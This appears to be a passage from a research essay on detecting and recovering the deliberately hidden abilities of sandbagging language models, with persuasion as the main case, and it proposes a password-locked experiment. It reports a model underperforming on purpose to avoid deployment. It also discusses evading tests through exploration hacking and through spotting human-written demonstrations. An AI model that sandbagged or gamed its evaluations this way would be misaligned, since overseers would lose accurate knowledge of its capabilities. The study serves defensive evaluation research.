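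Adding random noise to a model's weights usually makes its answers worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, suggested that the noise might also disrupt whatever makes a model underperform, while leaving its ability partly intact. Their method requires access to the weights but no demonstrations.

The method is a form of best-of-n. The researchers tested 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, then divided the best accuracy among the 500 or so noisy versions of the model by its accuracy without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models, and from 1.18 to more than 10 for models that underperformed because of an instruction or a password lock.

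They also tested Mistral Large on 30 maths problems after it had read that a high score would prevent its deployment. Nobody told it to underperform, but it got only 66.6% right and sometimes wrote that it was giving wrong answers on purpose. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 tries.

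Later tests were much less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of only 1.09 on the tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed, compared with 1.04 on tasks where the models performed well. Some models improved with noise even when they weren't holding back. Le and colleagues report that noise failed on all eleven password-locked models they tried.

Another problem with using noise to test persuasion is that someone has to score every noisy version of the model. Giving 100 readers to each of 500 versions would take 50,000 people, and even if all the versions were equally persuasive, the best would appear about 6 percentage points better than average by luck. An automated judge would be cheaper but may be unreliable on the strange text that noisy models write.

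Le and colleagues had more success with a targeted change. They compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to its honest value. On multiple-choice questions, this closed 94% to 101% of the performance gap in all eleven models without retraining. It also worked on three coding models but was unreliable on a general one, and it didn't restore coherent answers in models with a tougher kind of lock.

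The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. In the main tests, these came from using the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have. The direction also depended on the cause of the underperformance, so an evaluator couldn't find it by telling the model to do badly and comparing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to solve this problem by writing the beginning of the model's reply, which recovers part of the hidden ability and can be used in place of an honest example.

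The bus-fare evaluator could try this without the rest of the method by supplying an opening sentence full of facts and letting the model continue. It may not work on every model. According to Redwood Research, some researchers think that models detect when someone else has written part of their response and become more cautious.

### Whether training would work for persuasion

Nearly all of these tests used tasks with a checkable answer. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks, and that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals. Redwood Research doubts that the locked models in its experiments understood that they were sandbagging.

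Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets out what a developer would have to show before claiming that training had removed underperformance:

1. If the model would hold back in the final test, it also holds back during training.
2. The training signal penalises it for holding back.
3. Training then removes the behaviour that it penalises.

The first condition can fail when the final test covers something that training didn't. Clymer gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task in the test half, training doesn't correct it. Similarly, a model might argue as persuasively as it can about bus fares but hold back when asked to talk an engineer into switching off a monitor.

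Training a model to stop holding back on one task only sometimes improves its performance on others. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one locked subject usually restored performance on other locked subjects, even when each had a different password. Demonstrations from a subject where the model had never held back were much less effective. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, training Cedar on science questions raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, because it was holding back on both. Training Oak on reasoning problems did not improve its score on the puzzles. An evaluator should therefore train on the kind of persuasion that matters most, and keep some policies and audiences out of training to check whether the improvement carries over to them.

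A model may also be able to detect from the wording that it didn't write a demonstration. It could then imitate demonstrations faithfully in training and still hold back when writing its own text. Redwood Research suggests mixing human-written passages into the model's own writing at irregular points, so that it can't predict whose words come next. That would be easy to do with 200-word messages, though editing them without making them less persuasive would take some care.

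Persuasion differs most from coding on the second condition. Training on demonstrations penalises a model for holding back only if the demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could write. AI systems already out-persuade elite debaters, so human demonstrations could make a model less persuasive, for example by teaching it to write short replies with few facts.

Another model could supply better demonstrations, selected with best-of-n and retested on people. The result would then depend on how good the other model is. If the model under test is the most persuasive one available, the demonstrations may not bring out its full ability, as happened with the locked models that learned from Llama 7B.

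A reward based on people's reactions doesn't have that ceiling, but it is very noisy. Suppose the model can write a full-effort message or one that is 4 pp weaker, and a different person reads each. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reader of the weaker message gives the higher rating 44% of the time. The reward still penalises holding back on average, but it would take many comparisons to detect this. Persuasion has one advantage over maths, which is that its effects come in degrees. One dull message can still be slightly better than another, so training nearly always has something to reinforce.

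A reward model reduces the noise but may fail to predict the outcome that matters. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained predictors for three outcomes of conversations about giving money. They predicted the amount donated and later changes of mind better than chance, but not whether people agreed to donate. A model trained on the predictions of agreement would have had almost no real signal to learn from.

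The third condition looks more likely to be met. Clymer argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that training should be able to instil with few examples, much as it can remove refusals, and the success of single demonstrations supports this. The condition is less likely to hold when a model rarely holds back. In the earlier example, a model that left out its strongest 5% of messages lowered its average effect by only 0.3 pp. Correcting this completely would raise the average reward so little that training might well reinforce something else first, such as adding more facts to every message.

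Reinforcement learning also depends on the model trying strong messages, and exploration hacking could prevent that. For persuasion, then, training seems likely to correct a model that holds back broadly on the topics used in training. There is much less reason to expect it to correct a model that omits only a few exceptional messages or holds back on one sensitive kind of manipulation.

### The missing experiment

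There seems to be no published experiment that hides a model's ability to persuade people and then tries to recover it. Such an experiment would be feasible with the methods already used for coding and maths:

1. Researchers prepare two versions of the same open model. One is password-locked, so that its messages are about 4 pp less persuasive without the password. The other is honest and has had a similar amount of unrelated training.
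2. They confirm the 4 pp gap on people, using harmless policies such as bus fares.
3. A second team receives both versions without the password and without knowing which is which.
4. That team tries five methods on each version: varied prompts, demonstrations by people, demonstrations by another model, repeated selection, and reinforcement learning with a judge.
5. New participants read messages from every resulting version, with and without best-of-n selection.

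A gap of 4 percentage points is realistic, since AI systems lost about that much when held to the debaters' speed and message length. The honest version is essential because demonstrations might make any model more persuasive. A method that adds 3 points to both versions has probably taught them something new, whereas one that adds 3 points only to the locked version has recovered hidden ability.

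The comparison would need about 41,000 people. An 80% chance of detecting that a method adds 2 percentage points more to the locked version than to the honest one requires about 3,100 readers per group. Testing each version with five methods and an untreated baseline takes 12 groups, and the locked version with its password is the 13th. At $2.50 per person, the comparison would cost about $100,000. Measuring the selected messages as well would roughly double that, and choosing them or training on human reactions would cost extra. The total would still be comparable to that of the three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025.

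Another version of the model could hold back on only a few policies, while the second team trained it on others. This would show whether Oak's pattern, where training on one task did not help with another, also occurs in persuasion. Researchers could also vary the cause of the underperformance, because Redwood Research considers a few diverse examples better evidence than many similar ones.

Such an experiment can test recovery only up to the level of persuasion that researchers have already seen with the password. If a model could persuade people in a way nobody had observed, the researchers couldn't build a locked version to test for it. They would also have to keep the trained models private, because any method that worked would produce a more persuasive model than the one they started with.
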